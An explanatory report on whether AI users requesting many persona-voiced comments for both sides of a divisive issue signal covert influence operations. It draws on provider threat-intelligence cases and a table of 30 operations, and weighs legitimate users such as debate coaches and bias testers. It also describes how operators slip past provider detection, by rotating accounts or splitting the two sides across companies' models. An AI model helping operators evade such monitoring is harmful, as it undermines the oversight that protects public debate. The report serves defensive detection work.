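# Requests for both sides of a divisive issue at scale as a sign of AI misuse

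## What the suspected signal is and where it comes from

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Some influence operations publish on both sides of a dispute at once, using accounts in the names of invented people, and some operators now use AI models to write their content. A company that runs an AI model (a provider) can see how accounts use it, so it might look for users who request large amounts of content both for and against the same divisive issue. That search would also find debaters, journalists, teachers and researchers.

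Two users might send almost the same request for 100 short comments on a proposed tariff, 50 for it and 50 against, in the voices of different ordinary people, such as a steelworker, a soybean farmer and someone who imports bicycle parts. One user coaches a school debate team and wants the students to practise answering unfamiliar objections. The other runs a hundred fake social media accounts and will post one comment from each. The model could give both users identical text, but people who come across the fake accounts won't know, as the students do, that the steelworker is made up.

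The hiding is essential to the definition, so a trade association that publishes a thousand pro-tariff comments under its own name is not running an influence operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, has a similar definition, which covers efforts to influence public debate or decisions that "rely in part or in whole on covert activity".

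### Opposed content, volume and personas

"Both sides at scale" runs three features of a request together, and each of them is innocent on its own.

A two-sided request is one or more requests from the same user for content that supports opposed positions on the same issue. Such requests are very ordinary. A student planning an essay on tariffs makes one, and so does a voter who wants to understand a ballot measure.

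People request large amounts of text just as often when no divisive issue is involved. A shop may need 500 product descriptions, and a charity may want 40 versions of an appeal to send in its own name.

A persona is an invented identity that supplies the voice for a piece of writing. Novelists invent them, and a company that trains call-centre staff may want thirty personas of angry customers. A persona is deceptive only if someone leads readers to believe that the person exists.

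A signal is an observable feature of use that makes misuse more or less probable. The suspected signal is the combination of opposed content, high volume and many personas, which is plausibly a better signal than any one of them alone. But the debate coach's request has all three, so the combination doesn't prove misuse.

### Why back both sides

Supporters of a tariff have little reason to write fifty good comments against it, but a person who doesn't care whether it passes may have several.

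One possible explanation for such requests is a conflict-seeding operation, an influence operation that backs opposed sides to deepen a division rather than to make one side win. The fullest official account is in the social media volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in October 2019. Soviet propagandists had mostly supported leftist groups. According to the committee, their Russian successors have no ideology to defend and can take up any useful position, including the far left's and the far right's in the same week. The committee cites a 2018 study for the French government, which adds the condition that the movements the Kremlin supports should compete with one another.

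Another reason to post on both sides is to make people give up on the argument. For that purpose, it hardly matters which side a comment takes. Leonid Volkov, a Russian opposition politician, described the aim as making the internet "so stinky that normal people won't want to touch it". A 2015 analysis by Finland's public broadcaster found that many Finns dropped out of online discussions because of trolls.

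Money is a simpler motive. Some firms sell influence operations, a trade called influence-as-a-service, and two clients may want opposite sides of the same issue promoted.

An operator who wants to provoke conflict has to pick an issue on which people already disagree, such as immigration, guns or race. Alexander Sharavin, who heads a military research institute in Moscow, gave the example of telling the British that the Queen is bad, which would have no effect because there is no existing resentment to exploit. Debate coaches choose the same subjects because they also need issues on which people disagree, so the topic of a request is weak evidence about who sent it.

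### The Internet Research Agency

The best-documented operation of this kind came before generative AI. Staff at the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company directed by the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin, posed as Americans on social media. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the IRA's American department had more than 80 employees by July 2016, and IRA operatives produced over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets.

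Ludmila Savchuk, who worked there, had a quota for each shift of five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. According to documents leaked in 2014, each worker had to maintain six Facebook accounts and tweet 50 times a day from ten Twitter accounts. The debate coach's hundred comments fall short of Savchuk's quota for one shift. A provider could set a volume threshold between the two to flag Savchuk but not the coach, but it would also flag a coach who prepared three topics in one day.

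The IRA's most active Facebook pages covered a wide range of American politics. "Stop A.I.", short for "Stop All Invaders", campaigned against illegal immigration, while "Brown Power" supported immigrants' rights. "Being Patriotic" defended gun ownership, and "Blacktivist" posted about police brutality. Staff first attracted followers with content that a group already liked, such as pride in its heritage or support for veterans, and then posted things to make them angry.

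In May 2016 the IRA brought two of these audiences together. The page "Heart of Texas", which eventually had over 250,000 followers, advertised a protest to "Stop Islamization of Texas" at noon on 21 May, outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The page "United Muslims of America", with over 325,000, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither set of advertisements mentioned the other event. People came to both, and the two groups shouted at each other while local news crews covered it live. The IRA organised both events from St Petersburg for $200. John Kelly, head of the social media analytics firm Graphika, told the senators that it was "kind of like arming two sides in a civil war".

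The Justice Department's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, alleges that the agency's staff organised two opposing rallies in New York for 12 November 2016, just after the presidential election. One was to show support for Donald Trump and the other was titled "Trump is NOT my President".

*United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018), a Justice Department complaint against the wider project's chief accountant, describes the operation's methods. One member advised colleagues not to use headlines from Breitbart when posting in a liberal group, or from the Washington Post or BuzzFeed in a conservative one. Prosecutors also say that operators created three Twitter accounts for a conservative audience on about 4 September 2017, and two for a liberal audience over the next two days. One of the liberal accounts had more than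 33,000 followers by the following May. No court had tested these allegations when prosecutors filed them, but they closely match what the senators found in the platforms' own data.

The IRA did take a side in the 2016 election, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found its activity "almost invariably supportive" of Trump. Some of its content for left-leaning audiences seems to have served the same purpose. According to the Justice Department, the Instagram account "Woke Blacks" told followers they would be better off not voting than voting for Hillary Clinton, and "Blacktivist" paid to promote a post in favour of Jill Stein, a third-party candidate. Someone who only counted posts for and against the police would have seen an operation on both sides and missed that it favoured one candidate. The term "conflict-seeding" describes the IRA's work on race and immigration well, but it is a poor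 description of its work on the election.

### Two studies of its accounts

*Acting the Part* (Arif, Stewart and Starbird, 2018) grew out of a study of how activists argued about the Black Lives Matter movement and police shootings. For that study, the researchers had collected 58.8 million tweets from 31 December 2015 to 5 October 2016, using search words such as "gunman" and "shooting". In November 2017 Twitter released a list of 2,752 accounts that it linked to the IRA, and the researchers recognised some of the names.

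The researchers used their existing data to map who had retweeted whom. The map split into two communities, one on each side of the argument, and 29 of the listed accounts were firmly placed in it, some in each community. The researchers read those accounts' tweets, profiles and linked websites, and found that the operators had imitated ordinary members of whichever side they had joined.

Different accounts took the different sides, so a person looking at any single account would not have seen that the operation was arguing both. The researchers had also closely studied a conversation that included these accounts before they learned from Twitter's list that the accounts were fake. They had not been looking for fakes at the time, but this still suggests that good imitations don't stand out from their text alone.

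The other study, *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018), compared how often bots, trolls and average users tweeted about vaccination between July 2014 and September 2017. It also analysed the messages under a hashtag associated with Russian trolls. The trolls posted about vaccines more often than average users did. They posted equal numbers of messages for and against vaccination, according to the 2021 review *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*. Bots that spread spam and malware pushed antivaccine messages instead.

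Broniatowski and colleagues concluded that the trolls were promoting discord, and that an even split creates a false equivalence on a question where the public had largely agreed. So another reason to back both sides is that it can make a settled question look open. The equal numbers fit this explanation, but they would also fit trolls who mainly wanted to pass for ordinary people with opinions, just as IRA staff had to write nonpolitical posts as cover. Counting messages isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

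Later work suggests the pattern is less tidy. *Identifying and Analyzing Health-Related Themes in Disinformation*, a 2021 study of left-wing and right-wing Russian trolls, found that both groups covered health topics from weight loss to vaccines but differed significantly in how much they wrote about 17 of them. The right-wing trolls wrote more about eight of those 17. So the two groups often wrote about different things instead of answering each other point by point. A filter that looked for 50 comments for and 50 against might be more likely to flag a debate coach than a real operation.

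### What a provider sees and what a platform sees

In 2016 nobody outside the IRA could read its drafts. Facebook had the finished posts, the followers, likes and shares they attracted, and payment records showing that the IRA had bought almost all of its advertisements in rubles. Followers of "Heart of Texas" saw only what looked like a page run by angry Texans.

When someone running an influence operation writes with a provider's AI model, the provider has the prompts, the outputs and account data such as the user's language and working hours. It can see one user write as a steelworker and then as a farmer, where a social media platform would see two unconnected accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation of Chinese origin that wrote comments both for and against tariffs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations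 as one of seven kinds of misuse.

In principle, the provider can also see an operation earlier, before it has published much. OpenAI banned one group that appeared to be just starting its work. Its members had used ChatGPT to draft a kind of document that a platform would never see, an internal performance review with timelines, target platforms and instructions for maintaining the accounts.

The provider's records stop once the operator copies the text and leaves. Another group used ChatGPT to polish and translate letters to a US senator, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group ever sent them. OpenAI also could not tell whether the followers of the tariff operation's accounts were real people. To learn what happened to an output, investigators have to search for it on the public internet or get help from a platform. Providers also don't always detect an operation before platforms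 do. The tariff investigation began with a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook. An operator who runs a downloadable model on private hardware leaves no trace with a provider.

This is awkward because the coach and the operator differ in what they do with the text after it leaves the model. The provider can see the writing best, but the platform is in the best position to detect deception.

Investigators often rate operations that reach the public on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* defines six categories. Category 1 operations stay within one community on one platform, Category 4 operations are amplified by mainstream media, and Category 6 operations lead to a policy response or other concrete action, or include a call for violence. The Houston protests would reach at least Category 4, on a budget of $200.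 The scale suits operations meant to go viral better than those with quieter aims, and because it measures spread, a dishonest operation can still score low.

### From known operators to unknown users

Senators and researchers started from accounts that the platforms had already tied to the IRA, then looked at how those accounts behaved. A provider starts from the behavior, a user asking for both sides at scale, and has to estimate how likely it is that the user is an operator. That likelihood depends on how many other people make the same request.

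A false positive is a legitimate user, such as the debate coach, whom the provider flags as an operator. The base rate is the share of all accounts that run influence operations. Nobody outside the providers knows that share, but it is almost certainly tiny. If it is, even a signal that nearly every operator shows can flag mostly legitimate users.

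## Influence operations that wrote for both sides

Most of the public evidence on how influence operations use AI models comes from threat-intelligence reports, in which a provider or platform describes misuse it found and stopped. Between 2024 and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described at least four operations that wrote for both sides of an issue or political divide.

### Comments for and against one policy

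The clearest case is the Chinese tariff operation, which OpenAI exposed in June 2025 and named "Uncle Spam". The operators posted comments on X and Bluesky under the names of invented people, and often wrote for and against tariffs in the same working session.

That is very close to the debate coach's request. OpenAI didn't say how many comments or ChatGPT accounts there were, so it's hard to say whether a volume threshold would have distinguished the two.

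The operators also made requests that a coach would have no reason to make. They asked when to post for the largest audience, and they asked for code to collect user profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. They also wanted help working out people's personal characteristics and affiliations from the profiles. They had ChatGPT draw logos for profile pictures, including one for a Bluesky account called "Veterans for Justice". These personas were less balanced than the tariff comments, because the operators concentrated on US veterans who disliked the current administration.

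Most of the X posts got few or no likes or reposts, and OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale.

"Sneer Review", another operation of likely Chinese origin that OpenAI exposed the same month, argued both sides of only one subject, the US government's closure of its foreign aid agency, USAID. The operators generated short comments, some praising the closure and some criticising it, and posted them on TikTok and X.

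The operators took one side on every other topic. They wrote dozens of comments attacking *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. They also wrote 220 comments in English and Urdu for a video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist and critic of Chinese investment, of appearing in a pornographic film. TikTok showed 199 comments on that video, so the operators had probably written most of the comments visitors saw.

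The personas in Sneer Review were poorly developed. One TikTok account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and many of the X accounts had cartoon profile pictures. A main account would post something and other accounts would reply to make it look like a conversation.

The operation appeared to get more engagement than Uncle Spam. Two of its TikTok videos collected 25,000 likes between them, and its main X account's posts typically had about 10,000 views each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3 on the assumption that these figures were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if they turned out to be fake, as the comments were.

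### Partisans of both candidates

Storm-2035, an Iranian operation, posed as both progressives and conservatives in 2024. OpenAI's first statement on the case, *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, describes five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets and a dozen X accounts, some written in a progressive voice and others in a conservative one. OpenAI's fuller account that October, *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), adds that different X accounts posed as supporters of each main presidential candidate.

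The operators used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for the websites and short comments in English and Spanish for the social media accounts. One Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. The operators also generated posts about beauty and fashion. OpenAI found no sign that real people had widely shared any of this material.

An account that poses as a member of one political side doesn't necessarily argue for that side. The IRA's "Woke Blacks" account, for example, posed as a left-leaning voter to discourage left-leaning people from voting. OpenAI described Storm-2035's personas in more detail than their arguments, so the operation's arguments may have been less balanced than its mix of personas suggests.

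Storm-2035 came back after the ban. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) covers five ChatGPT accounts used to write a small number of tweets and articles for Storm-2035 and another Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM). By June 2025, Storm-2035's operators were asking in Persian for about a dozen tweets at a time. According to OpenAI, the tweets supported Latino rights, Scottish independence, Irish reunification and the Palestinians, and praised Iran's military. The operators posed on X as residents of the US, the UK, Ireland and Venezuela. A typical tweet had 150 to 350 views and no likes.

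None of the topics in that second round had an opposing side, so a filter for two-sided requests that might have caught Storm-2035 in 2024 would have missed it a year later.

### One news story with two slants

The largest of the four operations used Claude, Anthropic's model, through a single operator account to fill about 70 fake local news sites. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-54002 and traced it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers on six continents.

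Some of the articles were original. Others were real journalists' articles that the operation had Claude rewrite with a political slant for a particular country and audience. Each prompt specified the same machine-readable format, an exact length, and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the result automatically. Each article appeared under the name of an invented journalist. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the stories and spread them.

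In some cases the operation rewrote the same source story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 8,913 articles had an opposing version. If each prompt asked for one article, as the fixed format suggests, no single prompt asked for both sides. Only someone who noticed that two prompts started from the same story would see the pattern.

Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, because most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers.

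An earlier case looks similar but may not belong with these four. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator who ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. Claude wrote replies in the persona's voice and language, and decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

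These personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, much wider contact than OpenAI found for Uncle Spam or Storm-2035. No post went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred steady contact and mostly promoted moderate views. Anthropic described the clients' aims as varied, but didn't report that any two clients wanted opposite sides of the same issue promoted.

### Why an operation would do this

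An operator might write for both sides to deepen a division, to serve clients who disagree, or to gain followers in several camps. The published cases provide much stronger evidence for some of these motives than for others.

Uncle Spam is the best evidence of an operation writing for both sides to deepen a division. OpenAI judged that its content was probably meant "to exploit existing political divisions rather than to promote a specific ideological stance". OpenAI inferred this from what the operators wrote, and cites no instruction or plan that states it. The operators' questions about posting times would also fit an attempt only to build an audience. Still, writing for and against tariffs in one sitting is difficult to explain as ordinary propaganda, and nothing in the case points to paying clients. Conflict-seeding is the most probable explanation, though the evidence for it is moderate.

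Sneer Review's comments on USAID are a weaker case. OpenAI gave no motive for them, and described the operation's topics as closely aligned with China's interests. Some of the comments that supported closing the agency argued that the closure was necessary because American tariffs had caused so much economic hardship. Supporting the closure and criticizing the tariffs could both suit a Chinese propagandist. Sorting the comments by their position on USAID would make the operation look more neutral than it was.

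The reports on Storm-2035 don't settle what it wanted from its American partisans, and they offer only weak support for each of two possible motives. The headline of OPB's *OpenAI says Iranian group using ChatGPT tried to sow division* (2024) gives division as the aim, which fits the personas. The operation may instead have wanted an American audience for its views on Gaza, one of its main themes, and both progressive and conservative followers could have served that purpose. Its beauty and fashion posts fit this second explanation. OpenAI suggested that they might have been there to build a following or make the accounts look authentic.

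Anthropic concluded that LKM Company changed its political positions according to who was paying. LKM is an advertising agency that publishes slanted news aimed at Brazil, France, the United States and the Democratic Republic of Congo, so it probably has paying clients, although Anthropic could not confirm any. The evidence that these clients disagree with each other is poor. The only interest Anthropic could identify was in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, where 318 articles, under 4% of the output, generally took the Congolese government's side. There is no sign of a Rwandan customer on the other side.

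The agency might have produced the opposed rewrites before it had customers for them. The operation designed its articles to raise the sites' search rankings, so the agency could have been building up left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and planning to sell access to them later. In that case, the immediate aim was to gain readers in several political camps, even though the business was influence for hire.

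Anthropic's 2025 case is stronger evidence that influence-as-a-service exists, because the operator kept separate sets of narratives for different clients. It is not evidence that the clients disagreed, since clients in different countries can want different things without being on opposite sides of an issue.

Of the possible motives, gaining followers has the least direct evidence, though people do build audiences with invented commentators. In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 channels and accounts that featured AI-made pundits or deepfakes of real ones, and thought that some might exist to make money from views. The content tended to be anti-Western instead of covering both sides, so it shows only that audience-building is a plausible motive for using AI personas.

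Another, smaller reason to write for the other side is that an argument looks more real when somebody disagrees. A Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Nine—emdash Line" posted attacks on Hong Kong's pro-democracy figures. In one instance, which OpenAI called unusual, it found that an operator had used ChatGPT to write a reply praising the people the operation had just attacked, and had posted it from a second account. One friendly reply among large sets of hostile comments doesn't make the operation neutral, and the reply may have been meant to make the thread look lively.

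### Operations that took one side

Most operations that used these models supported only one side. "High Five", which OpenAI connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, promoted President Ferdinand Marcos and attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte. The operators had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about politics and suggest themes for replies. They then had it write many comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long, and posted them from dozens of fake TikTok accounts and from Facebook accounts that typically had no friends. They also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the operation.

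High Five posted at least thousands of comments, and none that OpenAI found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. It had high volume, many fake speakers and a divisive subject, so it fit the suspected signal except that it wrote for only one side.

The same is true of "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans of various backgrounds and asked for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They posted these beside links to real news stories about the power grid. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

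Like Uncle Spam, a second Chinese operation in the same publication, "Tech and Tariffs", wrote short comments about American tariffs for fake X accounts. Its operators only criticised the tariffs, and they told ChatGPT to put President Trump in their cartoons and leave out Xi Jinping. A filter for opposed content would therefore have matched only Uncle Spam.

The pattern goes back to OpenAI's first large set of cases, in May 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), the set included Doppelganger, a Kremlin-linked operation that tried to undermine support for Ukraine, and Spamouflage, which promoted China and attacked its critics. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* also lists IUVM, which published articles against the United States and Israel, and an Israeli company called STOIC. STOIC wrote in favour of Israel on the war in Gaza, and in India's elections it criticised the ruling party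 and praised the opposition. A firm can evidently work on disputes in several countries while taking only one side in each.

OpenAI reported similar cases in 2026. In February it described a person connected with Chinese law enforcement who had tried to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same month it banned accounts that wrote posts and comments for Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI blocks Kremlin-linked propaganda network using ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that promoted a supposed research institute, whose "sovereignty index" rated Russia favorably and marked down Western countries.

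In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, the Russian "Dark Clark" and the Iranian "Bogus Bylines". Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Bogus Bylines used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes both operations as propaganda against adversaries.

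### Two sides that turn out to be one

Anthropic described nine influence cases in September 2026 and reported opposing content on the same story in only one of them, GTG-54002. A crude classifier could mistake some of the other eight for two-sided operations.

In Kenya, one operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. Some praised a cabinet secretary for stopping an increase in electricity tariffs, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. All of the tweets supported the government, even though they mentioned both camps.

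An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, posted many attacks on both the Iranian government and the monarchists who also oppose that government. It used the slogan "Neither Shah Nor Sheikh", and its purpose was to promote the MEK.

An influence operation can also exploit a division from one side. A Turkish technology company sold a platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts and targeted Malaysian voters, constituency by constituency, on race, religion and royalty. Anthropic's account of the case includes a request for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister and false allegations against an opposition politician. It doesn't mention any content for the opposition.

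### The count

The table marks an operation "yes" if a published description of it includes content that supports opposed positions or is written in the voices of opposed political camps. "No" means the description covers content for one side only, though the operation may have published a few posts for the other. Operations that returned after a ban are listed once. The list is incomplete, since OpenAI's reports of October 2024 and February 2025 contain more cases.

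| Operation | Published | What it wrote | Both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | OpenAI, May 2024, via GZERO Media | Content by a Russian group with sloppy English | Unclear |
| Doppelganger | OpenAI, May 2024, via Michigan Public | Against support for Ukraine | No |
| Spamouflage | OpenAI, May 2024, via Michigan Public | For China, against its critics | No |
| IUVM | OpenAI, May 2024, via GZERO Media | Against the US and Israel | No |
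| STOIC | OpenAI, May 2024, via GZERO Media | For Israel; against India's ruling party | No |
| Storm-2035 | OpenAI, August 2024 | Progressive and conservative voices on US politics | Yes |
| Stop News | October 2024; again by OpenAI, October 2025 | For Russia's role in Africa, against France and Ukraine | No |
| A2Z, also the 2025 multi-client case | OpenAI, October 2024; Anthropic, April 2025 | Political content for clients in several countries | Unclear |
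| Sneer Review | OpenAI, June 2025 | For and against closing USAID; otherwise for China | Yes |
| High Five | OpenAI, June 2025 | For Marcos, against Duterte | No |
| VAGue Focus | OpenAI, June 2025 | Posts by fake analysts, mainly to gather intelligence | Unclear |
| Helgoland Bite | OpenAI, June 2025 | For Germany's AfD party, against the US and NATO | No |
| Uncle Spam | OpenAI, June 2025 | For and against US tariffs | Yes |
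| Nine—emdash Line | OpenAI, October 2025 | Against Marcos, Vietnam and Hong Kong democrats | No, apart from one reply |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | OpenAI, February 2026, via Bloomberg Government | Plans to discredit the prime minister | No |
| Fish Food | OpenAI, February 2026, via RBC-Ukraine | Posts and comments for Rybar | Unclear |
| Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI, June 2026 | Against US data centres | No |
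| Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI, June 2026 | Against US tariffs and technology policy | No |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August 2026 | For Russia, against Western governments | No |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI, October 2026, via Antoniuk | Against Ukraine, in Latin America | No |
| Bogus Bylines | OpenAI, October 2026, via The Straits Times | Against Iran's adversaries | No |
| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | Anthropic, September 2026 | For Russia and the government, against France | No |
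| GTG-54002, LKM Company | Anthropic, September 2026 | The same news story with opposite slants | Yes |
| GTG-84005, Malaysia | Anthropic, September 2026 | For the prime minister, against an opponent | No |
| GTG-24015, Russian state media | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pro-Russian news for several regions | No |
| GTG-34001, Iranian institutions | Anthropic, September 2026 | For the Iranian state | No |
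| GTG-54006, Bangladesh | Anthropic, September 2026 | For the Awami League, against its rivals | No |
| GTG-84006, MEK | Anthropic, September 2026 | For the MEK, against the government and monarchists | No |
| GTG-54004, Kenya | Anthropic, September 2026 | For the government, against the opposition | No |
| GTG-84002, United Arab Emirates | Anthropic, September 2026 | Against the Muslim Brotherhood | No |

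Of these 30 operations, four wrote for both sides, 22 took one side and four are unclear. A2Z and Anthropic's multi-client case share a row because OpenAI later linked them to the same actor.

### What a two-sided filter would miss

If the table were a fair sample, a perfect detector for two-sided content would flag four in 30 influence operations, a recall of 13%. If all four unclear cases were also two-sided, it would flag eight, or 27%. Either way, it would miss most operations, including High Five with its thousands of comments.

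A real filter would do worse than a perfect one, partly because of the "at scale" condition. Storm-2035's operators requested about a dozen tweets at a time in 2025 and the Kenyan operator requested 50, while the debate coach wants 100 comments. A provider could add up an account's requests over several weeks, but operators can spread their work across accounts and companies. One supporter of the Awami League in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, according to Anthropic, and the actor behind A2Z used both ChatGPT and Claude. An operator who wrote the pro-tariff comments with one company's model and the anti-tariff comments with another's would look one-sided to both companies.

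Some operations don't use the provider's model for their main content. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses. Much of what the operation's fake research centre published was real research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. When OpenAI checked 36 articles on the International Burke Institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work, and the operators had used ChatGPT only for the social media posts that advertised the site. In cases like these, a filter that compares the positions in a user's requested texts has little to compare.

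Counting operations may even overstate how well the filter works. Sneer Review counts as a "yes" because of its comments on USAID, but a provider that looked only at its work on Baloch or *Reversed Front* would have seen a wholly one-sided operation.

### Why published cases are a selected sample

The 13% figure describes operations that providers found and chose to write about. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse. It selected its 2025 examples because they illustrated emerging trends. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, including hackers and scammers as well as influence operations. It hasn't published how many smaller cases it dealt with quietly.

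This selection could inflate the share of two-sided operations, because a provider that wants to publish novel cases has a reason to include them. A marketing firm that writes ten-word compliments to a president is less interesting, and such cases may be much more common than the table suggests.

It could also push the share down. Investigators rely partly on a consistent political line to link accounts to each other and to a sponsor. For example, OpenAI used the pro-China content of Tech and Tariffs as part of its case that the operators were serving the Chinese Communist Party's interests. Operators who write for both sides leave less evidence of that kind, so investigators may be more likely to miss them, or to find half of the operation and mistake it for the whole.

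## Debate, journalism and research that produce the same requests

Legitimate users also ask for both sides of divisive issues, and some ask for far more text than any influence operation that a provider has described.

### People who need both sides

Organisers usually assign debaters a side by draw or coin toss, in some formats only minutes before the debate starts. Teams in American policy debate argue about one topic for a whole school year and switch sides between rounds, so each team needs a case for the proposal, a case against it and answers to both.

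Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 43 elite debaters an AI model to practise with. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the AI had already been more persuasive than they were in text conversations. Over two four-hour sessions, they could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and return to any point in their own earlier conversations to see what it would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they weren't measurably more persuasive. They practised only the positions they had voted to defend. A debater who is assigned a side at random would want the same help with the opposing position.

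Teachers need contrasting texts on one subject, and perhaps thirty different ones so that pupils can't copy each other. Asking for a text without naming a side may not produce a balanced one. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write about 212 political issues without specifying a position. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, took a consistently positive or negative view of 111 of them. A few of the 212, such as domestic violence, have only one acceptable side, but the vast majority are contested. A teacher who wants both sides may therefore have to ask for each explicitly.

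A reporter about to publish a story on a minister's tariff plan might ask for the best objections to the plan, then for the minister's best answers, to find gaps in the story before readers do. That takes a handful of requests, so a volume threshold would seldom affect reporters.

A political campaign needs its opponent's arguments as well as its own. Staff play the opponent in practice debates and write answers to the complaints that volunteers will hear on doorsteps. A campaign might ask for fifty attacks on its own candidate in the voices of fifty voters, and the provider would see one account requesting text for and against the same person. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) counts creating campaign content among the legitimate requests in its tests.

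Novelists and game writers need characters who disagree. A game set in a town with a contested election could easily use 500 lines of dialogue from residents on both sides. Röttger and colleagues collected real users' requests for political writing, and "story" and "script" were among the common formats. One user wanted a spy film.

The same collection gives a rough idea of how common political writing requests are. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening prompts from five datasets of real conversations and removed non-English prompts and those clearly unrelated to politics or writing. A classifier then found 32,100 prompts about political issues, of which about 8,700 asked for help with writing. That is roughly one in 200 of the original prompts, and the true share is probably higher because non-English requests weren't counted. The figure counts single prompts, so it doesn't show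 how many users asked for both sides.

### Bias tests

Researchers come closest to the suspected pattern, because many experiments need opposed texts that match in everything except the side they take.

To test a model for political bias, a tester writes two prompts that request the same kind of text from opposing sides of an issue, such as an essay arguing that tariffs protect workers and another arguing that tariffs hurt them. The model receives each prompt in a separate conversation, so it can't adjust one answer to fit the other. A grader then compares the answers.

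Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from formal essays to humour. AI models graded the answers. A model that wrote three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The graders also checked whether answers acknowledged counterarguments and whether the model refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, xAI's Grok 4 96% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%.

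Those gaps are small, and the choice of grader matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Anthropic also acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

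Anthropic tested Gemini and Grok by sending each model 2,700 prompts written from opposed viewpoints. From the prompts alone, Google and xAI would have seen a customer asking for both sides of 150 political topics.

IssueBench is much larger, with 2,490,576 prompts. Röttger and colleagues took real users' writing requests and had annotators replace the subject with a blank but keep any spelling mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about" followed by the blank. They then filled each of the 3,916 resulting templates with each of the 212 issues in a neutral, a positive and a negative version. The neutral version shows which side a model takes by default, and the other two show whether it will write for the side the user wants. The models mostly wrote for the requested side, although strong default positions were harder to shift. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models' defaults were closer to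 the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

For their tests, the researchers used 1,000 of the templates, which reduced the set to 636,000 prompts, and collected five answers to each. A model that went through the whole set would write 3.18 million texts, including 5,000 from positive prompts and 5,000 from negative ones on every issue. That is a hundred times what the debate coach wants on tariffs. The prompts would also look as if they came from hundreds of different people, since that many people wrote them.

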